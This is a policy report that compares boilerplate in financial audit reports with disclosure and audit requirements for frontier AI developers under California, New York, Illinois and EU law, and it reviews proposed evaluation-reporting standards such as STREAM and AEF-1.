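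Earlier studies had linked precisely written matters to a positive effect in the capital markets. Seebeck also found that this effect was weaker when reports were more alike. This may help reconcile the results on investors, since precise reports could have had some value even though the average report had no measurable effect. The companies with precise reports may also simply have had more happening that year.

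Pappert (2023) found the same repetition in Germany after comparing key audit matters at the companies in the DAX 30, then the country's main share index. The reports had become more specific to each client, but similar wording was common, especially when the same auditor wrote about the same issue at the same company. In the most extreme cases, the matters were identical. A heading can reasonably stay the same if the risk does, but something about the company's estimates or the auditor's tests probably changed during the year.

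Federsel (2024), in *Fresh‐look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, studied European key audit matters and found that a new audit firm could overcome the pressure towards standard text, whether the change was mandatory or voluntary. Replacing only the partner in charge may do less, partly because firms tend to rotate their staff gradually.

In the US, the average number of critical audit matters per report has also fallen, from 1.51 in 2020 to 1.27 in 2024, a drop of about 16 per cent, according to Accounting Today. In 2024, 77 per cent of the reports with any critical audit matters had only one. The pandemic made many estimates unusually difficult in 2020, which could explain part of the fall. The PCAOB was concerned enough to start a project on the causes, and Ideagen's *PCAOB continues the focus on critical audit matters* quotes it as considering more guidance or changes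 to the standard.

Ciferi, a website with guides for auditors, says that a 2024 review by the Dutch regulator, the AFM, found boilerplate to be the most common fault in key audit matters, with nearly identical descriptions at companies in the same industry. Ciferi gives no title or reference for the review, so the claim is unconfirmed, and it could be a garbled version of findings about fraud. The AFM examined 32 audits and found that the work on at least one fraud risk was insufficient in two-thirds of them. The Dutch accountants' professional body found template wording in the fraud sections of many reports, according to Ciferi's *What is controleverklaring (Dutch auditor's report)?*.

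### How auditors choose what to write

The auditors whom Griffith and colleagues studied had put great effort into the new rule. Their firms ran trials for two years, wrote guides and templates, and sent drafts through several rounds of review at head office. Along the way, five informal rules emerged:

- don't be an outlier
- never report zero matters
- include at least one matter that will recur next year
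- don't surprise the client
- don't surprise the people who read the report

The second and third rules probably explain many of the reports with a single matter. An auditor who reports one recurring issue each year never has to justify leaving the section blank. But investors then can't tell an easy audit with one token matter from a hard audit with one serious problem. The auditors were confident that their reports met the standard but doubted that they were useful. Even very experienced auditors found it hard to explain what a high-quality matter would contain.

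Fear of lawsuits doesn't fully explain this caution. In *How auditors identify and report key audit matters*, Maroun and Duboisée de Ricquebourg (2023) interviewed 42 senior staff at audit firms in South Africa, where litigation is less common than in the US. Legal liability was not a main concern when the interviewees chose which matters to report, but their choices were still quite uniform. Firms used templates with set questions, and reviewers and regulators checked the paperwork. Just under a fifth of the interviewees thought that copying a good past example in a difficult case was sound professional judgement.

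Some partners ignored the pattern. One partner chose four key audit matters, including one that didn't fit the firm's guide or its reports on similar clients. That matter stayed in the report, and the firm updated its guide. Another partner insisted on talking to the client's investor relations team and reading analysts' reports. On two audits where the team had found no key audit matters using only the guide, this revealed significant issues. The firm made the step part of its policy.

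These are anonymous accounts by people describing their own firms, so they can't show how often this happens. They suggest that specific reporting depends on having someone senior enough to depart from the template. They also show how a departure can become standard, since a partner's new idea goes into the guide that other teams follow.

In *Standard KAMs, Canary KAMs, and Naughty KAMs*, Maroun and Duboisée de Ricquebourg (2025) interviewed a small group of well-informed investors, who disregarded key audit matters that were repetitive or generic.

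### Failure, old news or a hidden success?

The reports are more specific than the identical pages they replaced, and some are very good, so calling the reform a failure goes too far. It has still clearly fallen short of what its supporters promised. The market did not react, the auditors themselves were sceptical, repetition grew, and the trend in the UK was in the wrong direction.

The idea that investors already knew the risks has the best direct evidence, because Lennox and colleagues tested it against two alternatives. It explains why the market reacted so little, but not the repetition. It also applies mainly to large listed companies that many analysts follow. Investors in a company with little outside coverage might learn something new from the same paragraph.

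On the most hopeful reading, the reform changed what companies did before they published anything, and the changes to management's notes support this. But companies usually publish those notes in the same annual report as the auditor's opinion, so if the notes had contained important new information, prices should have moved when the report came out. Any benefit was therefore probably that companies took more care over their estimates. Researchers find this effect the hardest to measure, and the UK studies disagree about it.

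The reform seems to have modestly improved audit reports and companies' own disclosures, mostly early on, while giving investors little information they could trade on.

### What would carry over to AI

The basic structure of ISA 701 would suit an AI audit quite well. An auditor reviewing a developer's safety claims could choose the two or three hardest judgements, explain why each was hard and describe the work done on it. METR already does much of this in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The exception for withheld matters is also a good model, although AI auditors would use it more often because some biological and cyber details are dangerous to publish. Under the exception, the auditor decides what to withhold and records the reasons, whereas AI developers often decide what to redact from an evaluator's report.

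The most important difference is probably that AI auditors have no agreed criteria comparable to accounting standards. When a financial auditor names goodwill as a key audit matter, rules developed over decades define what goodwill is, how to test its value and what counts as an error. The auditor also gives an opinion on the accounts as a whole. Without such criteria, an AI auditor's paragraph on biological misuse would have to include the threshold and the result, because readers could not rely on a general opinion that everything was materially correct. Findings like KPMG's on Rolls-Royce, which are optional in most financial audits, would be essential.

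The guidance on original information would be harmful if AI auditors copied it. It makes some sense in finance because companies must already publish detailed accounts. But an AI developer may have published very little about a safeguard or an internal incident, so an auditor who could refer only to public facts would have almost nothing to write about.

For the same reason, the weak response from investors is a poor basis for predicting how people will respond to specific statements about AI. Analysts can often work out a listed company's main accounting risks without the auditor's help, but outsiders can't easily work out how a model behaved in an unpublished test. A specific statement from someone with inside access is therefore more likely to contain new information.

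The drift towards standard text is more likely to carry over to AI evaluation. Financial auditors drifted that way despite explicit guidance, regular inspections and a regulator that publicly praised originality. AI evaluators have fewer old reports to copy from, which may keep their wording varied for now.

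## What must frontier developers and their auditors disclose by law?

Until August 2025, the companies that train the largest AI models could mostly decide what to tell the American and European public about safety. They must now comply with the EU's AI Act and a California law, SB 53. New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect in stages in 2027 and 2028 and will require an annual outside audit. Two more California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, apply to auditors instead of developers.

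| Law | What becomes public | How much detail | What the company may remove | Penalty for misleading statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Safety framework; a transparency report for each new model | Framework "describes" the company's approach; "summaries" of risk assessments | Whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws | Up to $1 million per violation |
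| RAISE Act (New York) | The same | Framework "describes in detail"; "summaries" | The same | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | The same, plus an audit report and a summary of it | As in California, plus a "detailed assessment" of internal controls | The same | As in New York, for developers only |
| AI Act and Code of Practice (EU) | Summary of training content; where necessary, summaries of the framework and model report | "High-level descriptions" of risk results; far more for the regulator | Details that would weaken safeguards; sensitive commercial information | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading the Commission |
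| SB 813 (California) | No findings about any developer | Verifiers send the state "summaries" of their methods | The same grounds as SB 53 | The verifier may lose its designation |
| AB 1405 (California) | A register of auditors | A signed, dated statement in the report to the client | Not applicable, as the client receives the report | Removal from the register; referral to the Attorney General |

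### A low minimum

The three state laws all apply to frontier developers, which they define as companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Much of the report is basic information, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps it took under its safety framework.

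"Catastrophic risk" here covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The definition does not cover bias, child safety or advice on self-harm.

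The bland paragraph about K-2, the invented model from the start of this report, would come close to meeting these requirements. "We worked with leading experts to test our model extensively" describes an assessment and says that outsiders were involved. "We put robust safeguards in place" describes a further step, and "does not pose an unacceptable risk" is a result. A court might decide that this is too thin to count as a summary, but SB 53 sets no minimum length or content for one. It also doesn't require the developer to disclose which version it tested, what access evaluators had, how uncertain the results are or what it left untested.

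The California legislature seems to have wanted more than SB 53 requires. In the law's opening findings, it complained that some developers' reporting was not consistent or sufficient and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law contains no standard format. In its analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

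DLA Piper (2026) calls the California, New York and Illinois laws very similar in scope and substance, apart from the Illinois audit. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act, requires a developer's safety framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities. California's law lists the same subjects but omits the words "in detail". New York's transparency report still needs only summaries. The Illinois law calls for the summaries to be in a machine-readable format so that people can verify claims more easily. Software could then compare hundreds of reports, but a sentence like the one about robust safeguards would still contain little to verify.

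### The risk in being precise

All three states prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own framework. The ban does not apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

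This exception matters for specific statements. If a developer publishes a test score and later finds that the test was flawed, as OpenAI did with SecureBio's biology test, it should face little legal risk if the mistake was honest and reasonable. A vague statement is even safer, because the state would first have to establish what a word like "robust" means.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and far less for the leading ones. New York lawmakers cut their maximum penalties by nine tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports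 that the governor signed the amendment in March 2026. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The penalty clauses cover only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that made a false statement would break the rule but not face a fine under those clauses.

A large developer can also be fined for breaking its own framework. This makes the framework enforceable, but it also gives the company a reason to write one that is hard to break. Suppose K-2's developer had promised stricter safeguards whenever the confidence interval for a biological test extended past 20 points. Anyone with the data could check whether it kept that promise. If it had promised only "safeguards appropriate to the level of risk", the state would have to argue about what was appropriate. The laws require companies to describe how they define their thresholds, but not to use numbers.

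### What the Illinois auditor has to examine

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires someone outside the company to check any of this. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028.

Law firms have described the audit in different ways. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* refers to "safety audits of frontier AI models", and DLA Piper also writes of audits of models. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, and Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, instead describe an audit of the developer's compliance.

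The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit "of compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10. That section requires developers to publish a framework and comply with it, publish transparency reports, send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally, avoid misleading statements, and justify redactions. The auditor therefore judges whether the developer followed the law and its own framework. Section 10 does not require the auditor to decide whether a model is safe enough or whether the framework is good.

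The line is less clear in practice, because an auditor sometimes has to look at the risk to judge compliance. If a framework requires extra safeguards once a model passes a threshold, the auditor needs to know whether the model passed it. Similarly, to check a claim that the biological risk is low against the ban on misleading statements, the auditor would have to examine the evidence, but only closely enough to decide whether the claim was reasonable and made in good faith.

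METR's reviews of Anthropic illustrate how the result of an Illinois audit could depend on what the developer's framework requires. In May 2026 METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research but not the survey offered as evidence for it. An Illinois auditor could have found substantial compliance if Anthropic had carried out the assessment its framework called for and summarised the result honestly. The survey's weakness would have mattered only if the framework set a standard for evidence, or if the weakness made Anthropic's conclusion unreasonable. In November METR found that some models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. An auditor would have found it harder to avoid that finding if the framework attached duties to the threshold.

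Two other sections of the statute complicate the question of what the audit covers. The audit doesn't directly cover the duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours, because that duty is in Section 15, but the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents. Section 17 lets a developer comply with an equivalent federal rule instead of the Illinois Act, but only if that rule requires audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks and critical safety incident reporting". Section 17 only describes acceptable substitutes, so it gives the Illinois auditor no extra duties. However, the audit it describes sounds broader than the one in Section 10, and some legislators may have thought they were voting for the broader version.

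### The contents of the audit report

The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10
- any material deviations, with an explanation of each and recommendations for improving compliance
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the developer has appointed senior staff to carry out its policies and given them enough power
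- the names of the people who worked on the audit
- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts among those people
- the methodology and the nature of the information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

Many voluntary reports would not meet these requirements. Information about conflicts of interest, the rarest item in the *Audit Cards* survey, is compulsory. The auditor must also have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer published.

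The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The Act forbids either of them to have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the audit's result. These rules would stop an auditor from owning shares in its client, but the auditor may still hope to be hired again next year. It is also unclear whether free computing power or privileged access to models, which METR discloses as a possible influence, would count as a financial interest or a conflict.

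The developer can also impose strict security measures, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises, limiting note-taking and forbidding copying. A company with valuable trade secrets has good reason to do this, but an auditor who cannot keep notes may find it hard to defend a critical paragraph months later.

### A boilerplate report that nearly complies

An auditor could cover every item on the list in a few sentences.

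> **This example is invented.** We have audited Calder AI's compliance with Section 10 for 2028. In our opinion, Calder substantially complied. We found no material deviations. Calder's internal controls are well designed and suited to the nature of its business. It has appointed senior staff to carry out its framework and given them appropriate authority, and its employees and contractors understand their responsibilities. The audit team was Jane Marsh, Paul Odell and Ruth Venn. Our firm has robust procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and no member of the team had a conflict. We followed generally accepted auditing standards, reviewed policies and records, and interviewed relevant staff. Signed, Jane Marsh, lead auditor.

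This passage could appear in another developer's report with only the company's name changed. Most of it still meets the text of the Act, since it includes the conclusion, the names and the signature. The sentence on conflicts is weak because "robust" describes no procedure. A short list of standard procedures would fix that without making the sentence more specific to Calder. The sentence on methods also gives little detail, but the Act requires only the "nature" of the information, and policies, records and interviews are kinds of information.

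The clause on internal controls is the one most likely to rule the report out, because two sentences of praise are not a "detailed assessment" in any ordinary sense. But the Act doesn't define "detailed". The firm could add four pages about Calder's committees, job titles and training courses without ever reporting whether any of them worked. A more useful assessment might be quite short:

> **Invented example, specific version.** Calder's framework requires its head of safety to approve each model before release. We checked all five releases in 2028. She approved four beforehand, but approved Calder 6.1 two days after its release because the release software did not check for her approval. Calder corrected the software in October, and we confirmed that it now blocks an unapproved release.

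A reader learns from this that a control failed, why it failed and whether the company fixed it. It still includes nothing about how dangerous Calder 6.1 was, and the Act does not require it to.

The Act also requires the audit to be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". This might make reports more specific, since a standard such as ISAE 3000 requires a report to identify its criteria and summarise the work. But the legislature did not name a standard, and the best-known American rules with that title are for audits of financial statements. It also did not specify a level of assurance, so unless the auditor states it, readers may not know whether "substantially complied" rests on reasonable or limited assurance.

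Clean reports are the easiest to fill with boilerplate. An auditor who finds a material deviation has to describe and explain it, which is hard to do in words that would fit another company, but one who finds none can leave that part of the report almost empty. How specific the reports are will therefore depend a good deal on what auditors consider "material" and "substantial", which the Act does not define.

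The ban on misleading statements would not rule out the Calder report, because it applies only to developers and the report may be entirely true. The Act sets no penalty for the auditor, though laws on fraud or professional misconduct could still apply. If the Attorney General objected to the missing detail, he or she would most likely pursue Calder, because a large developer can be fined for failing to publish a "compliant document". The risk of a fine gives developers some reason to refuse a report with too little detail, but no reason to ask for more than the minimum.

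### What the public and the state will see

The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary of the findings. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until well after January 2028.

In all three states, the developer may redact text only when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the redacted text for five years. In Illinois, it must keep the full audit report for as long as a frontier model is in use and for five years afterward.

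The requirement that redactions be "necessary" is fairly demanding, and avoiding embarrassment is not one of the listed reasons for them. But the company could plausibly redact the description of the Calder software fault on cybersecurity grounds, at least until it had fixed the fault. The Act gives the auditor no right to comment publicly on whether a redaction was justified, a right that METR obtained from Anthropic in October.

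Even the state may not see the complete report. Developers must send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. If either asks for access to the report itself, the Act grants it "with redactions". The legislature evidently expected the state to obtain some unredacted audit reports, because a separate clause exempts those in the state's possession from freedom of information requests. The Attorney General might be able to get one through an investigation. But the audit provisions do not clearly entitle officials to read the passages that the developer removed, and without them officials would struggle to judge whether a redaction was necessary.

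### Europe sends the detail to the regulator

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", which it presumes in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A developer that does not follow the Code must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

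A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to give the EU's AI Office a model report for each model it puts on the market. In the report, the developer must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that justification would no longer hold. It must also explain how it ran and scored its evaluations, include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and describe the access and resources it gave its own testers and outside evaluators.

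These requirements cover most of the details that made the second K-2 paragraph specific. They also address evaluators' access and when findings go out of date, two of the gaps that Staufer and colleagues found in published reports. The random samples are particularly useful because a regulator can use them to check whether a score means what the developer claims.

The public gets much less than the AI Office, which receives the model report without redactions unless a national security law requires them. A signatory publishes summarised versions of its framework and model reports only "if and insofar as" this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary of a model report needs to include only high-level descriptions of the results and the safeguards. The company may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would make its safeguards less effective.

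A developer could therefore send the AI Office the specific K-2 paragraph and publish something close to the bland one. This is defensible for biological tests, since officials can examine details that would be dangerous to publish. But outsiders cannot compare the two versions, so they have to trust the AI Office to notice if the published summary is too flattering.

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content, using an official template. This requirement would have ruled out Meta's description of LLaMA 2's training data as a "new mix" of public data. The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others with an interest in the data, and it gives readers little information about safety tests.

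EU fines can be much larger than those in the US. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a fine of 3 per cent would be $600 million, while the maximum for a repeated violation in New York or Illinois is $3 million. A developer risks the EU fine if it gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Because the rule includes incomplete information, it could cover an answer that is true but empty. But it applies to what a company tells the Commission and does not ban vague system cards in general.

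### California's rules for auditors

California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, but the bills will do less for public reporting than their titles suggest. SB 813 requires a state agency to decide by January 2028 how to designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. No developer has to hire one, according to the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary.

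Each designated verifier must send the agency and the legislature an annual report summarizing its standards and methods and any relevant changes in its funding or governance. The report could help outsiders judge the verifier if it reaches them, but it would not contain the results of any particular audit. The verifier can redact the report on the same grounds that SB 53 allows developers.

An earlier version of the bill would have created a commission to write a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard", with criteria for the safety, reliability and security of AI systems, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. These standards might have given auditors something like the agreed pass mark they lack today. Under the final law, the agency sets criteria for who may call themselves a designated verifier, and its working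 groups will only help to identify standards for audits.

SB 813 may strengthen companies' preference for a short, clean report. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit "has been performed" to a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive, apparently no matter how little the auditor wrote. The agency can consider suspending a verifier for material misrepresentations in its audit reports or for poor documentation, but a verifier could write only boilerplate without doing either.

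AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering. According to the legislature's summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor must give the client a report with a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law's requirements. That statement will be the same in every report, but an auditor who signs it falsely can be removed from the register and referred to the Attorney General. Members of the public can also report misconduct, though they may struggle to spot it if only the client has the report.

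### What has happened so far

SB 53 lets a developer include its transparency report in a system card, so the long cards that Anthropic and OpenAI publish can serve as both. These cards go far beyond the legal minimum. OpenAI's account of GPT-Rosalind-6, for example, includes a threshold and adjusted scores, much more than a summary of a risk assessment would need. SB 53 is hard to credit for this, because both companies published long cards before it took effect. The law probably matters more as a minimum for developers that would otherwise publish nothing. Even then, a company that mentions outside evaluators without naming them, as Google DeepMind often did, can argue that it has described the "extent" of their involvement.

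The best-known accusation under SB 53 concerned vague wording in a developer's framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misalignment. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required these safeguards because the company had treated the coding model as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods, which it believed this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but told Fortune it was confident it had complied.

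Both readings were possible, and this kind of ambiguity makes it hard to enforce a document that the company wrote itself. An Illinois auditor would have to choose between them and is likely to favor the client's. A useful audit report would at least disclose that its conclusion depended on that choice.

The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. It can also demand documents and run its own evaluations. Model reports are confidential, so the public may not find out when the AI Office sends one back as inadequate unless the dispute ends in a formal decision.

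### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no one can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding".

A promise to hire an external auditor leaves open most of the questions Illinois tried to answer, such as what the report must contain and who may remove passages from it. Trump had promised to appoint someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

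The accord probably cannot take the place of the Illinois audit. Illinois will accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute only if it requires independent audits under rules at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. The accord is voluntary, so it does not require audits. Unless Congress or a federal agency adopts such a requirement, the companies that signed will still need an auditor under the Illinois law in 2028 if they meet the state's thresholds.

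## Which reporting standards are proposed, and would they work?

The new laws on frontier AI require summaries but leave open what they should contain. Several groups have tried to fill this gap by listing what developers, evaluators and auditors should report. The lists overlap a good deal. They differ most in whether a report's author must give a reason for the final judgement and whether anyone checks what the author reports.

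### STREAM's 28 criteria

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed list, with 28 criteria, but it covers only the reporting of benchmark tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring method. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". The group that wrote it includes staff of METR, SecureBio and GovAI, and consulted 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

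| Category | What the author must supply |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The capability and the kind of attacker the test concerns; the scores that would point towards or away from danger; a sample question and answer |
| Construction and grading | The number and format of questions; how the grading criteria were written; who or what did the marking, and how well markers agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version; the safeguards that were active; the methods used to draw out the model's best performance |
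| Performance | Typical or best scores; their uncertainty; the number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How people did on the same test and who they were, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion and its evidence; what would have changed it; forecasts; the time allowed for interpreting results; notable disagreements |

Some of the 28 are alternatives, such as those for human and automated marking, so no more than 23 apply to any one test.

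Each criterion has a minimum and a standard for full credit. For danger thresholds, a report meets the minimum if it states whether the score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability. For full credit, it must give the range of scores that would count as such evidence, justify that range, and disclose whether the developer chose it before or after running the test. In McCaslin and colleagues' model answer, a score below 60 per cent, the level of science undergraduates, is strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill at fixing laboratory problems. A higher score is only weak evidence of danger and leads to more tests. Mowshowitz wanted something like this when he asked what result would have changed Anthropic's mind about Mythos 5.2.

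A fully satisfied criterion scores 1 point, a partly satisfied one 0.5, and a missing one 0. The total doesn't show which criteria a report satisfied. If 20 criteria apply, a report that partly satisfies all of them scores 10, and so does a report that fully satisfies ten and omits the other ten, even if the omitted ones include the most important result.

McCaslin and colleagues' standard measures only reporting, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the author describes it well enough for a reader to see the faults. All the information must be in the model report itself, even if the people who built the benchmark have already published it elsewhere. Readers then don't have to search for it, but reports that can already exceed 300 pages become longer. Version 1 also applies only to benchmarks, so it would exclude the K-2 test, which compared two groups of people, and Anthropic's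 exercise with teams of experts. McCaslin and colleagues offer some preliminary advice on reporting studies with human participants, but no criteria.

### What three model reports left out

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025. They chose developers that were already among the most open about these tests.

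| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | Laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 (55 per cent) |
| OpenAI's o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 (36 per cent) |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 (48 per cent) |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 (26 per cent) |

The developers' reports had different gaps. Across the three reports, 16 of the 23 criteria were partly met by at least one test, and eight were fully met. A developer could therefore improve its reporting a lot by copying what a competitor already did. For example, all three companies used a version of the same virology test, but Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals and no human scores, while Anthropic and OpenAI gave human scores and no confidence intervals.

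These omissions can change how a reader understands a result. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so a reader could see that it had improved but not whether it was good enough to be worrying. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model, because the experts took a harder version of the test.

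The format of a test can hide a difference between models. In OpenAI's o3 report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent on the virology test, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which wrote the test, later recommended asking for every correct answer, and on that harder version o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. OpenAI disclosed its format and could not have followed advice that SecureBio had not yet published. But few readers would have suspected a difference without a warning that the easier format might hide one.

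All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. None included a sample question, a full account of how the testers tried to get the model's best performance, or concrete conditions under which the developer would have reached a different conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, described one private benchmark as 33 questions on biological weapons and the steps to make them. Readers can't tell from this description whether the model had to recall facts or plan an attack.

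Reed and colleagues all helped write STREAM. They found that applying it still took some subjective judgement, so their counts are best read as approximate. For most tests, two of them scored separately, and then all three settled the differences, occasionally by majority vote. They also sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

The three reports came out before STREAM, so the comparison is a baseline and can't show whether the standard changes what developers write. OpenAI's later account of GPT-Rosalind-6 includes a threshold and other details of the kind STREAM requires, but OpenAI might have included them anyway.

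### The conditions of the test

STREAM has little on the relationship between the tester and the developer. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum last updated in December 2025, is about exactly that. Its full title refers to "minimum operating conditions" for independent evaluations. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise what it requires:

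- open-ended access to query the model, and ideally access to its internal workings
- enough computing power to explore and repeat tests
- enough time for a thorough assessment
- control by the evaluator over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results

An evaluator who wants to show that a test met these conditions has to disclose what access, how many days and what computing budget they had, and who gave final approval to the text. These were among the rarest details in the reports that Staufer and colleagues scored with their Audit Cards template.

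Control over presentation may be the hardest of these to report honestly in one line. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, a tick beside "analytic autonomy" would be defensible because OpenAI did not interfere with the conclusions, but it would not show that OpenAI had a legal right to block some of them.

Adan and colleagues object that the organisations drafting such standards already have the resources to meet them. Their example is a 2025 exercise, led by Singapore and the UK, in which national AI institutes jointly tested AI agents. Researchers from Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues found no record in public documents that Kenya ran a model itself or may reuse the tasks it helped to build, though its staff may have done more than those documents show. Even so, the statement "ten institutes tested the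 agents" would obscure these differences in role, and a reporting standard could easily require a description of what each institute did.

Those institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, Japan, the UK and the US. In July 2026 the network published guidance for outside evaluators. *Best Practice* covers automated tests of language models, in which software does the marking. It recommends that evaluators write down why they are testing, what they intend to measure and what they leave out. They should also document what each benchmark claims to measure and how well founded that claim is. If they adjust their prompts or marking scheme along the way, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

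This last record would be hard to fill with boilerplate because the changes differ every time. It would also reveal whether an evaluator had kept adjusting a test until the score looked right. The network also wants evaluators to check automated marking against human judgement on a representative sample. The joint exercise shows why, as its automated markers were least reliable in Kiswahili.

However, the guidance excludes attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, studies with human participants, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. Most of the disputes about the autumn 2026 system cards were about these kinds of evidence or what the evidence meant. An evaluator could follow every step of the guidance without assessing whether a model is too dangerous to release.

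A companion post with a broader scope, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, comes from the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The institute wants evaluators to report, at a minimum, the purpose of the test, the methods, the model and its settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. It also wants confidence intervals in almost every report. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 74 to 89 per cent, so a rival that gets 87 right may be no better. Like STREAM, these recommendations would help readers judge a test, but they don't require the evaluator to reach a verdict.

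### The audit report of Brundage and colleagues

Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit of a frontier developer end in a report whose purpose is to give a verdict. Each report would have the same five parts: scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations.

Audits could cover much more than they do under the state laws. Auditors would consider deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, the security of models and data, and social effects such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. They would look at the company as a whole, including the models it uses internally and how it makes safety decisions. They would verify the company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

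The invented report on Calder AI that nearly satisfied Illinois law would not meet this standard, because it included no level of assurance, no recommendations and no explanation of why the auditor thought Calder had complied. But an auditor who wanted to write as little as possible could add that the conclusion "reflects our consideration of the evidence as a whole", and all five headings would then have text under them.

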